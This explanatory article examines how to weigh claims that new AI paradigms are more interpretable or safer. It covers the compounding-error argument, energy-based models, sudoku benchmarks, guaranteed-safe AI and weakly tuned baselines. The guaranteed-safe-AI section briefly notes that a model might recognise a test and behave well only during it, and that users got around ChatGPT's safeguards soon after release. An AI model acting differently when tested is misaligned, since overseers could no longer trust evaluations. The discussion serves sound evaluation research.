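# Evaluating claims that a new AI paradigm is more interpretable or safer

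## What a new-paradigm claim asserts and how evidence bears on it

A new-paradigm claim is a claim that an AI system works on a different basic principle from current mainstream AI and is better because of it. In 2026, mainstream AI mainly means large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and that answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks by producing more text. Critics complain that nobody can explain in detail why an LLM gives the answers it gives, that it can state falsehoods with confidence, and that it is expensive to run. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further in July 2026, arguing that LLMs are useful but will never reach real intelligence.

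A claimant, the person or company making a new-paradigm claim, is usually responding to one of these complaints. AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded, wants its world models to be "controllable and safe". These models predict how an abstract summary of a scene will change instead of predicting every pixel. On its product page *Kona 1.0*, Logical Intelligence promises "Certainty, Not Probability" from an energy-based model, which scores candidate solutions by how badly they break a set of constraints. Guide Labs introduced a language model in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and says users can trace its every output to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand and to the training data. Jev, a model from the start-up TypeSafe AI, is attractive mainly for its speed and price. It returns choices and probabilities instead of prose, and the company's founder, Almeida (2026), says in *Introducing System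 One Models and Jev* that it is 40 to 200 times faster than existing LLMs. Unconventional AI, in *Introducing Un-0* (2026), presented an image generator that runs on simulated oscillators as a step towards computers that need about a thousandth as much energy as today's.

### How a transformer language model works

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information to each token's list from the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun it stands for. Another step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary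 comes next. After "the capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris".

Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what the layers do, and they start out random. During training, the model predicts each next token of a real passage and receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the penalty, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue text fluently. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on people's preferences between answers or on tasks whose answers a program can check.

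The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. A 500-token answer takes 500 runs, each of which depends on the one before.

No one writes down a rule or a reason at any point in this process, which is why people find the result hard to interpret. The basic penalty also favors likely text, which may be false or harmful. The alternatives change different parts of the procedure. Jev drops the writing loop and returns all its answers in a single pass. According to Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning*, Kona likewise generates a complete chain of reasoning at once. Steerling-8B still writes text but sends most of its predictions through explicit concepts. AMI Labs changes what the model has to predict. It grants that generative training has been "astonishingly successful" for language, but objects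 to using it on data from cameras and other sensors, which contain much that no model could predict. Un-0 changes the digital arithmetic that the whole procedure runs on.

### Jev and Un-0

*A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) describes Jev as a smart "if" statement. Ordinary code can branch on whether an order exceeds 100 dollars, but not easily on whether a message sounds angry. With Jev, a programmer sends some data and a list of questions with predefined possible answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. In Copes's example, the data are a message from a company, and the questions are whether it asks to sponsor a newsletter (yes or no), which of three kinds of product it describes, and how specific the request is (a position on a scale). The surrounding code sends a price list if the probability of a sponsorship request exceeds 0.9 and the product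 is a developer tool. Otherwise, it leaves the message for a person.

Almeida credits a new architecture, a sampler that produces all outputs in parallel, and a training method that aims at calibrated answers. A model is calibrated if about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Almeida also writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This claim is credible if it means that Jev never returns a value outside the programmer's list, and it is easy to test because one counterexample would disprove it. But Jev can still choose the wrong item on the list, so AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page, tells users to evaluate the accuracy of Jev's decisions on their own tasks.

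Un-0 needs a little physics. An oscillator is anything that swings in a regular cycle, such as a metronome, and two metronomes on one table will pull each other into step or into opposition. Un-0 simulates thousands of them. Each has a phase θ, its position in the cycle, which changes according to

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and Kᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator *j* pulls on it. Training sets the speeds and the pulls. To make a picture, the model lets the oscillators run for a fixed time and then reads an image out of the result. Unconventional AI hopes to build the same system in circuits, where the physics would solve the equation without any digital calculation.

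Unconventional AI reports a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 6.74 on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The company says this score equals that of leading conventional methods "when they were first published", which is easier than matching today's methods. The Next Web made a stronger claim, reporting that the results were comparable to those of state-of-the-art diffusion models.

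The energy use of Un-0 on an oscillator chip cannot be measured yet. Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, lists six versions with 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators, all of them simulated without an oscillator chip. The company writes that Un-0 "validates that modern AI workloads can run more efficiently on physical substrates". A simulation can show that oscillators are able to make images, which is a real result, but it cannot validate the efficiency claim, because the energy use of a future chip is still a forecast.

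### Five claims in one

A new-paradigm claim sounds like a single assertion. It usually contains five, and any of them can be false while others are true:

1. The system performs well.
2. The new principle is the cause of the good performance.
3. The system is more interpretable than existing ones.
4. The system is safer than existing ones.
5. The advantages survive at larger scale, in bigger models and on harder tasks.

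Not every claimant asserts all five. Unconventional AI, for example, promotes energy savings, and for Un-0 those are the advantage that has to hold up. AI evaluation researchers already treat several of the five separately. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and sorts them partly by what they measure, with separate categories for performance, safety, robustness and cost. It excludes interpretability on the grounds that evaluation concerns a system's behaviour rather than its inner workings.

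An invented example shows why evidence for one claim may not support another. A start-up offers a bank a loan-screening model that reduces each application to forty labelled factors, such as "steady income". On the bank's old records, it correctly predicts whether a borrower will default in 91 percent of cases, against 88 percent for the bank's existing model. Then an analyst at the bank trains a model of the old type on the start-up's records, which the start-up had cleaned of errors, and it also reaches 91 percent. The improvement came from the cleaning, not the forty factors. The analyst also finds that the "steady income" factor mostly tracks the applicant's postcode. The model is still 91 percent accurate, but the label is misleading, and a model that sorts people by neighbourhood under another name may well do more harm than the one it was meant to replace. Nobody has tested whether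 the start-up's design would perform as well on ten times as many records.

The five are not wholly independent. There has to be some advantage before anyone can ask what caused it or whether it lasts. Interpretability may also help with safety, since a person who can see what a model computes has some chance of catching a dangerous computation. Still, each needs its own evidence. Customers can confirm that Jev is fast and cheap to buy by timing it and checking their bills, and Almeida invites people to do so. But Almeida also concedes that TypeSafe cannot prove its price is unsubsidized. If investors are paying part of the bill, a low price is weak evidence that the new design is efficient. Even an unsubsidized price would not show which of the three innovations lowered it, or how much of the reduction comes simply from giving up free text.

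### Terms for comparing systems

A *baseline* is the existing method against which a new one is compared. The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of the claimed advantage. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and Almeida gives a range of $0.20 to $10 for existing LLMs, so Jev's input is about 5 times cheaper than the cheapest LLM's and about 240 times cheaper than the most expensive one's. Ferreira (2026), in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, relayed a higher figure of 445 times cheaper, perhaps because Jev charges nothing for output. For a user with fixed categories and plenty of past examples, the right baseline may be an ordinary classifier, a small model that does one sorting job, rather than an LLM.

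In a *matched comparison*, both methods get the same data, computing power and tuning effort. Tuning (short for hyperparameter tuning) is the search for good settings that training does not learn, such as the size of the model. Matching the data was enough for the bank's analyst to overturn the start-up's story.

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. For instance, Guide Labs removed the pathway that lets Steerling-8B bypass its concepts and found only a small effect on several tasks. In Un-0, the obvious part to replace is the oscillators. If a more ordinary component produced equally good images, that would mean the physics contributes little to their quality. Unconventional AI has released code for its own ablations, so outsiders can try such experiments themselves.

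A *held-out test* uses data that developers neither gave the model nor looked at themselves during development. *Leakage* occurs when a model receives information in training or tuning that it would not have in real use, which inflates the test score. If the bank's records had a field for "passed to debt collectors", a model could predict defaults very accurately from the old files but would be useless on new applicants, for whom the field is always blank. Burden and colleagues point out that public benchmarks have a related weakness, because test questions that anyone can download may end up in the training data, and repeated testing on one benchmark encourages developers to fit their systems to it.

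### What "interpretable" and "safe" can mean

Sometimes "interpretable" means only that a person can read the output. Jev is interpretable in this sense because its answers are short and come with a probability. Users can see from the probability how confident the model is, but not why. In a stricter sense, a model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, like a short list of rules. Large models cannot meet that standard, so their developers offer explanations instead. Some developers analyse a finished model from outside. Others, such as Guide Labs, build models that are interpretable by design, in which the explanation is part of the computation.

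Either sort of explanation can fail on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. "Steady income" was a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the bank's decisions. People who claim a new paradigm also often include control in what they call interpretability. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, describes "a new paradigm" of models that are auditable, steerable and understandable, but these are different properties. For example, a developer may find a setting that reliably makes a model more polite without knowing how it works.

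The meaning of "safe" varies even more. Burden and colleagues use it to cover both harm that a malicious user draws out of a system and harm that arises from the system's own design and behaviour, which researchers call the alignment problem. They treat robustness, or steady behaviour when irrelevant details change or unusual cases arise, as separate, though many buyers would call an erratic system unsafe. LeCun's term is "controllable", and VentureBeat quotes him as saying that his kind of world model can, "by construction", only accomplish the goals people give it. For Logical Intelligence, safety means that a system stays within stated constraints.

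These senses can conflict. A perfectly controllable system will do what a fraudster tells it to, and a guarantee about constraints covers only the constraints someone specified. The audience matters too. Burden and colleagues observe that regulators and business customers both ask for "capability evaluations", but regulators want to know whether a system is safe to release, and customers whether it can take over a task.

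### How far a result should move an opinion

Once the claim is precise, probability theory gives a rule for weighing evidence about it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

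A favourable benchmark published by the claimant can be weak evidence for the claim, even when the result is impressive. *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (Logical Intelligence, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind between Kona and LLMs, but the numbers here are invented. If the claim is true, such a benchmark will very probably appear, say with probability 0.9. If the claim is false, it may well still appear, say with probability 0.6, because the claimant chooses the task, the baseline and whether to publish at all. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a reader who began at odds of 0.25 (a probability of 20 percent) moves to odds of 0.375 (about 27 percent).

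On the same numbers, failing to get a favourable benchmark result would be more informative than getting one. A true claim fails to yield a favourable result with probability 0.1 and a false one with probability 0.4, a ratio of one quarter, which would take the same reader from 20 percent down to about 6. A favourable result is therefore persuasive when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. An outsider can make it less likely in that case by fixing the test in advance and tuning the baseline properly, whereas a bigger margin on a test the claimant chose may make little difference.

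The ratio also has to be estimated separately for each of the five claims. A ratio of 1.5 might be fair for the claim that a system performs well at sudoku. But a safe system and a dangerous one could both be good at sudoku, so the ratio for the safety claim is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

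## Theoretical arguments: proofs, guarantees and claimed limits

A correct proof settles the question it addresses, but most proofs about AI concern a simplified model of a system or its surroundings, and only measurement can show how well that model fits. For instance, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem shows that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable, but not that a network built this way will learn well. The same caution applies to arguments that LLMs can never do something and to proofs that a new system is safe.

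### The compounding-error argument

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called autoregressive LLMs, meaning those that write one token at a time, "doomed". The case rests on a short calculation. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the first token is acceptable with probability 1 − *e*, the first two with probability (1 − *e*)², and a whole answer of *n* tokens with probability

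P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, this is about 0.7 percent. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". A later slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, adds the condition "assuming independence of errors".

The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points to three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. If the model instead repairs 95 percent of its errors, the rate of permanent errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer rises to about 78 percent. The model still writes one token at a time and makes just as many mistakes, so the argument depends on the assumption that errors are permanent.

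Repairing a fixed share of errors only postpones the decline. At 10,000 tokens, the chance of success is back to 0.7 percent. The decline stops if the model can recover at any later point. Miranda represents this as a process that moves between "on track" and "off track". If text goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and gets back on track with probability 0.2, a very long text is on track with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 percent.

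LeCun could reply that a mistake the model later corrects never took the answer outside the correct set. The formula would then hold, but *e* would be the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects. That rate would have to be measured, because there would be no reason to assume it is anywhere near 1 percent.

The measurements so far suggest that repair is possible but unreliable. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that LLMs reliably fix an error when told that it came from someone else, yet fail to fix the identical error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3 percent. Developers can also build revision into the writing procedure. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) accepts LeCun's premise that errors accumulate when a model cannot take tokens back, and introduces a method that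 revisits recently written tokens and replaces some of them. The method works with existing models after light additional training, without a major redesign.

The other two assumptions matter as well. If errors average 1 percent of tokens but all occur in one answer out of twenty, the other nineteen answers are perfect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, on which the coherence of the whole text depends. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key tokens with error rate *a*, and the rest have a much lower rate *b*, the formula becomes

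P(correct) ≈ (1 − *a*)ᵏ × (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a hypothetical text with 25 key tokens that each have a 1 percent error rate and 475 others that each have a 0.01 percent error rate, the chance of success is 74 percent. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, the chance of success still declines exponentially, only more slowly.

### How an energy-based model works

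LeCun's preferred alternative is the energy-based model, and in January 2026 Logical Intelligence named him founding chair of its technical research board. Such a model assigns each candidate solution a single number, called its energy. Training makes the energy low for candidates that fit the problem and high for those that don't. To solve a problem, the system searches for a candidate with low energy.

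In sudoku, the problem is the set of printed digits and the candidate is a filled grid. A programmer could write an energy function by hand that counts the repeated digits in every row, column and box, so that a solved grid scores zero. But such a count moves in whole steps and gives little indication of which small change would help. A learned energy can be smooth, because the model represents its draft solution as a list of continuous numbers, *z*. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, published a model of this kind, which improves its draft by repeating the step

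zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − α∇E(zₜ; x)

Here *x* is the puzzle, *E* is the energy, ∇E is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and α is the step size. The model starts from random numbers, adjusts them to lower the energy until the slope is nearly flat, and then converts them into digits. It solves 99.9 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, a public collection of very hard puzzles.

Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) argues that energy-based reasoning avoids the main weakness of LLMs. The company's model, Kona, can score a half-finished piece of reasoning, find the part that breaks a constraint and revise it without rewriting everything that follows. No early choice is final, so the compounding-error formula does not apply.

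But a low energy does not prove that an answer is correct, because the descent can end in a dip that is not a solution. Chen and colleagues added a penalty in training to discourage their model from settling on wrong answers. Logical Intelligence says it builds for settings where behavior must be "provably correct rather than statistically likely", but its model Kona failed on about one puzzle in 26 in the company's own sudoku test. A few lines of ordinary code can check any finished grid with certainty, whether it came from Kona or an LLM.

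### Sudoku as a test of the claimed limit

That sudoku test was a public demonstration. In February 2026, after about a week, Logical Intelligence reported that Kona had solved 96.2 percent of hard puzzles, in 313 milliseconds on average. Leading LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, solved 2 percent overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9 percent. The company called the gap "an inherent structural limitation" that neither more computing power nor more sudoku puzzles could remove.

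Two of the test conditions favored Kona, and the company gave a reason for each. It disabled code execution because an LLM could write and run a brute-force solver, which would show its coding ability rather than its reasoning. That is fair for a comparison of reasoning methods, though a customer who only wants solved puzzles would leave code execution on. The company also did not fine-tune the LLMs on sudoku, because it thought this would test pattern recognition over memorized solutions. It says Kona never trained on solved puzzles either and learned only the structure of the constraints, but this still gave Kona sudoku-specific learning that the LLMs lacked.

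If LLMs are inherently unable to do a task, later LLMs will fail at it too. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, tested LLMs twice on Sudoku-Extreme. In April, three LLMs solved none of 200 puzzles, but in October, newer ones solved 44 to 68 percent of 50.

| System | Date (2026) | Puzzles | Solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kona | February | Logical Intelligence's demo | 96.2% | about $0.0003 |
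| LLMs in the same demo | February | Logical Intelligence's demo | 2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 | April | 200 from Sudoku-Extreme | 0% each | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October | 50 from Sudoku-Extreme | 44% | $0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50 from Sudoku-Extreme | 54% | $1.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50 from Sudoku-Extreme | 68% | $1.42 |

The puzzle sets and protocols differ, so readers cannot use the table to rank Kona against the October models. In Logical Intelligence's demo, the LLMs took up to 90 seconds before failing or running out of time. In October, Davis and colleagues allowed each model up to an hour and 100,000 tokens per puzzle. With only 50 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's true rate could easily be anywhere from 54 to 79 percent, but chance cannot explain a rise from 0 in 200 to at least 22 in 50.

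The October models still wrote out long chains of tokens. GPT-6 Astra used about 28,000 per puzzle on average, so a 1 percent chance of a permanent error per token would have made success practically impossible. Its actual success rate implies, very roughly, one permanent error per 73,000 tokens. Many of the remaining failures were unfinished attempts rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed.

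The argument about commitment does hold in a narrower setting. Davis and colleagues also fine-tuned a small LLM, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and required it to write all 81 digits without any working. It solved none of 256 test puzzles. On easier puzzles with one blank cell, a version trained for them was right 98.6 percent of the time. At that error rate per blank, the compounding formula predicts 64 percent success with 32 blanks, but a version trained for 32 blanks solved only 8.7 percent. A model that must commit to digits without reasoning first can therefore do even worse than the formula predicts, whereas the larger LLMs were able to reason before answering.

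Small specialized solvers are still far more accurate than any LLM at sudoku and need far less computation. Davis and colleagues built one with 800,000 parameters that trained for 13 minutes on one graphics chip and solved 99.988 percent of 422,786 test puzzles, in about 0.04 seconds each. It is a transformer that repeatedly refines a grid of possible digits. There is good evidence that other designs beat LLMs at sudoku, but also good evidence that LLMs can solve it. A company choosing a scheduling system may care only about which design performs better, but whether LLMs can solve sudoku at all matters to anyone who takes it as a sign that they have reached a dead end.

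### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs that a new system is safe face a similar problem of fit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known general proposal for such proofs. It starts from the premise that tests can find dangerous behavior but cannot rule it out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Even long tests can miss failures. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of driving its first million without a failure.

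The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. An upper limit on the probability of harm also counts as a guarantee.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank and reads the temperature once a minute. The specification is that the tank never exceeds 100 degrees. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute with the heater on and does not rise with it off. A safety rule switches the heater off whenever the reading is above 95. If the tank is at 95 degrees or below, it can reach at most 98 by the next reading. If it is between 95 and 98, the heater is off and the temperature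 cannot rise. A tank that starts below 95 degrees will therefore never exceed 98, whatever else the AI does.

The proof establishes something that no amount of testing could. But it does not apply to a reaction that produces its own heat or a thermometer that reads too low, because the world model leaves them out. It also does not rule out a toxic gas escaping at 90 degrees, because the specification covers only temperature. In each case, people could get hurt even though the proof has no mathematical errors.

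In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can write adequate world models for the situations that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the craft would land safely or that no transistor would fail.

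Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied to this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. In the tank example, "at most 3 degrees a minute" is a safe overestimate that holds for many tanks. Engineers can also monitor the real system and switch to a cautious backup if its behavior departs from the model.

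One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to expect such exaggerations to be both true and useful, and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The remark about monitoring is unfair, because monitoring protects against a wrong world model, which can undermine a guarantee even when the proof is correct. The worry about usefulness is more serious. If the engineers had to allow for a rise of 50 degrees a minute, they could prove the tank safe only by keeping it almost cold. For a complicated environment, the only assumptions certain to hold may be too loose to prove anything.

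Critics also object that nobody can write down everything people mean by "safe", and that guarantees might last only for short periods. Ammann answers that a specification can list conditions the system must avoid in one setting, and that people can at least read it and argue about it. Short guarantees may be enough if a verifier repeatedly checks that a trusted backup could still take over after the next step or two. This works if a safe state is always within reach, as it is for the tank.

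The two sides disagree most about biology. Ammann suggests that one could model how each of a virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and so show that the virus cannot infect people. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that a proposal in this area would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Nobody has demonstrated such a system, so the burden of proof is on its advocates.

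Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree much less about where proofs can help today. Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for well-understood domains such as power grids and software. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

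Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, and it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on automatically generated inputs.

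According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. In a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.

The proofs rule out memory errors in the programs for every possible input. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so a compiler mistake cannot invalidate them. Ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers often exploit them to take over computers.

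The guarantee is also narrow. A library that decodes an image into the wrong colors can satisfy it, as long as the library does not crash. The guarantee does not cover software that calls the library in ways that none of the 239 programs do, versions compiled for the processors in most laptops and phones, or faulty memory chips. A headline that calls the libraries "verified" is accurate only if it states these limits.

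The project is further evidence against the compounding-error argument. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, yet Claude, an LLM, produced 180 million lines of proofs. Errors are frequent but not permanent. As Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction*, it does not matter if an LLM writes nonsense, because the proof checker, a small and trustworthy program, rejects every invalid proof and forces the model to try again.

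For the same reason, a proof is equally trustworthy whoever or whatever wrote it. The proofs don't show how Claude itself will behave, and a valid proof from an energy-based model would not show that the model is safe either. Logical Intelligence already sells an agent, Aleph, that produces machine-checkable proofs, and by the company's own account Aleph coordinates LLMs as well as Kona. When a claimant offers "provably correct" results, the guarantee comes from the checker and the specification, which customers can use without adopting a new paradigm.

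## Comparisons against properly tuned existing methods

Most evidence for new-paradigm claims comes from comparisons in which a new system scores higher than an old one. The size of the gap depends partly on the new principle and partly on how much work went into tuning each system. People who invent a method spend months tuning it, but they often run the baseline once with default settings or copy its score from an old paper. A new method can therefore score much higher than a poorly tuned baseline even if the idea behind it is worthless.

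### How tuning alone creates a lead

Suppose two methods are equally good. With randomly chosen settings, each method's accuracy follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers try 100 settings for the new method and report the best result. They run the old method once with its default settings, which are no better than a typical random choice.

The best of *n* trials is below some score *x* only if all *n* trials are below it, so

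P(best of *n* ≤ *x*) = F(*x*)ⁿ

where F(*x*) is the probability that a single trial scores *x* or less. The expected best score therefore rises with the number of trials:

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best accuracy (%) | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |

Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, but it reports the best of 100 tuning trials while the old method is run once with default settings, and this gives the new method a 5-point lead on average. Each of the 101 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method wins about 99 percent of the time. A win therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.01, which makes it almost no evidence that the new method is better. If both methods got 100 trials, a 3-point lead would be much better evidence than the 5-point lead over the defaults, because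 it would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

Real defaults are usually better than a random guess, because somebody chose them for a reason, though perhaps for a different dataset. Based on the table, giving the baseline just 25 trials would remove almost 4 of the 5 points.

### Retuned baselines, 2017 to 2024

Researchers have found such false leads in many fields. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time and were the standard language models before transformers. One was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997. The other two were from 2016, the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated search (NAS). An automatic tuner tried about a thousand settings. The scores below are perplexities on a small standard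 collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Design (24 to 25 million parameters) | Published score | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

After retuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Much of its gain came from two training techniques that the newer designs had used from the start but the 2014 LSTM had not. Without either one, the retuned LSTM is 5 or 6 points worse. Readers relying on the published scores would have credited the new architectures with gains that an old one could also have had. The highway network improved by only 3 points. Melis and colleagues suspect that its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they consider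 nearly unavoidable when developing a model.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did the same for image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers gave seven variants the same architecture and searched for good settings separately for each variant on four sets of images. They scored the variants by FID, the measure that Unconventional AI reports for Un-0. With enough tuning, nearly all the variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the whole spread of results, since a single best score partly reflects luck and the amount of computation used for tuning.

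Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommender systems from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested methods that train a network to place similar images close together. When every method used the same network and had its settings tuned in the same way, methods published over several years showed only marginal gains.

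A baseline can also be weak because the wrong method was chosen for comparison. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 76 articles claiming that machine learning beat standard numerical methods for simulating fluids, and finds weak baselines in 60 of them (79 percent). A typical mistake is to compare a fast, imprecise neural network with a slow, very precise solver, when the same solver would also be fast at lower precision.

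### Weak baselines since 2025

The problem persists in graph machine learning, which makes predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used an LLM to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1 percent of the papers analyzed, at least one method had scored significantly better in another paper that was already available.

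That figure somewhat overstates the problem. "Significantly" refers to a statistical test, so the difference may be tiny. A paper that reports twenty scores has twenty chances to include a low one, and the best of many published scores for a method is partly due to luck. Some scores may also come from slightly different test procedures. A better measure of the problem is that in 38.5 percent of cases, the best published score would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the record on that dataset.

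Ritzert also checked the results against a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of neural network, which ignores the links. On Cornell, a small, old dataset, the best known MLP result beats every other kind of method in 57.3 percent of the papers that use the dataset. Outdated baseline scores are less common on datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best result.

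The largest of these studies concerns programs that learn to control a robot or play a game from recorded examples. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used nearly a million GPU-hours to train ten algorithms on 114 datasets, trying about 200 settings for most algorithm-dataset pairs. Tuning changed the algorithms' ranking. Behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had often ranked at the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked near the middle for continuous control (tasks such as moving a robot's joints), and a version that learns only from the better recordings ranked first on Atari games.

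In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, much as in the invented example. The ranking of algorithms took longer to settle, so a search can find good settings before it gives a reliable comparison. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 of the 57 continuous-control datasets, a different algorithm won in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the sets. A claimant who picks a dozen tasks can therefore often find a set that favors a particular method, even with perfect tuning.

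For large language models, the clearest evidence concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters during training. The usual one is AdamW, and the inventors of rival optimizers have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) tuned ten optimizers thoroughly across four model sizes and different amounts of data, and compared them only at the end of training. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Unlike the advantage in the invented example, this one is real, but it is smaller than claimed and shrinks as models grow. The largest model in the study was still far smaller than a leading LLM, so the trend may not hold at that size.

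### How a Kolmogorov–Arnold network works

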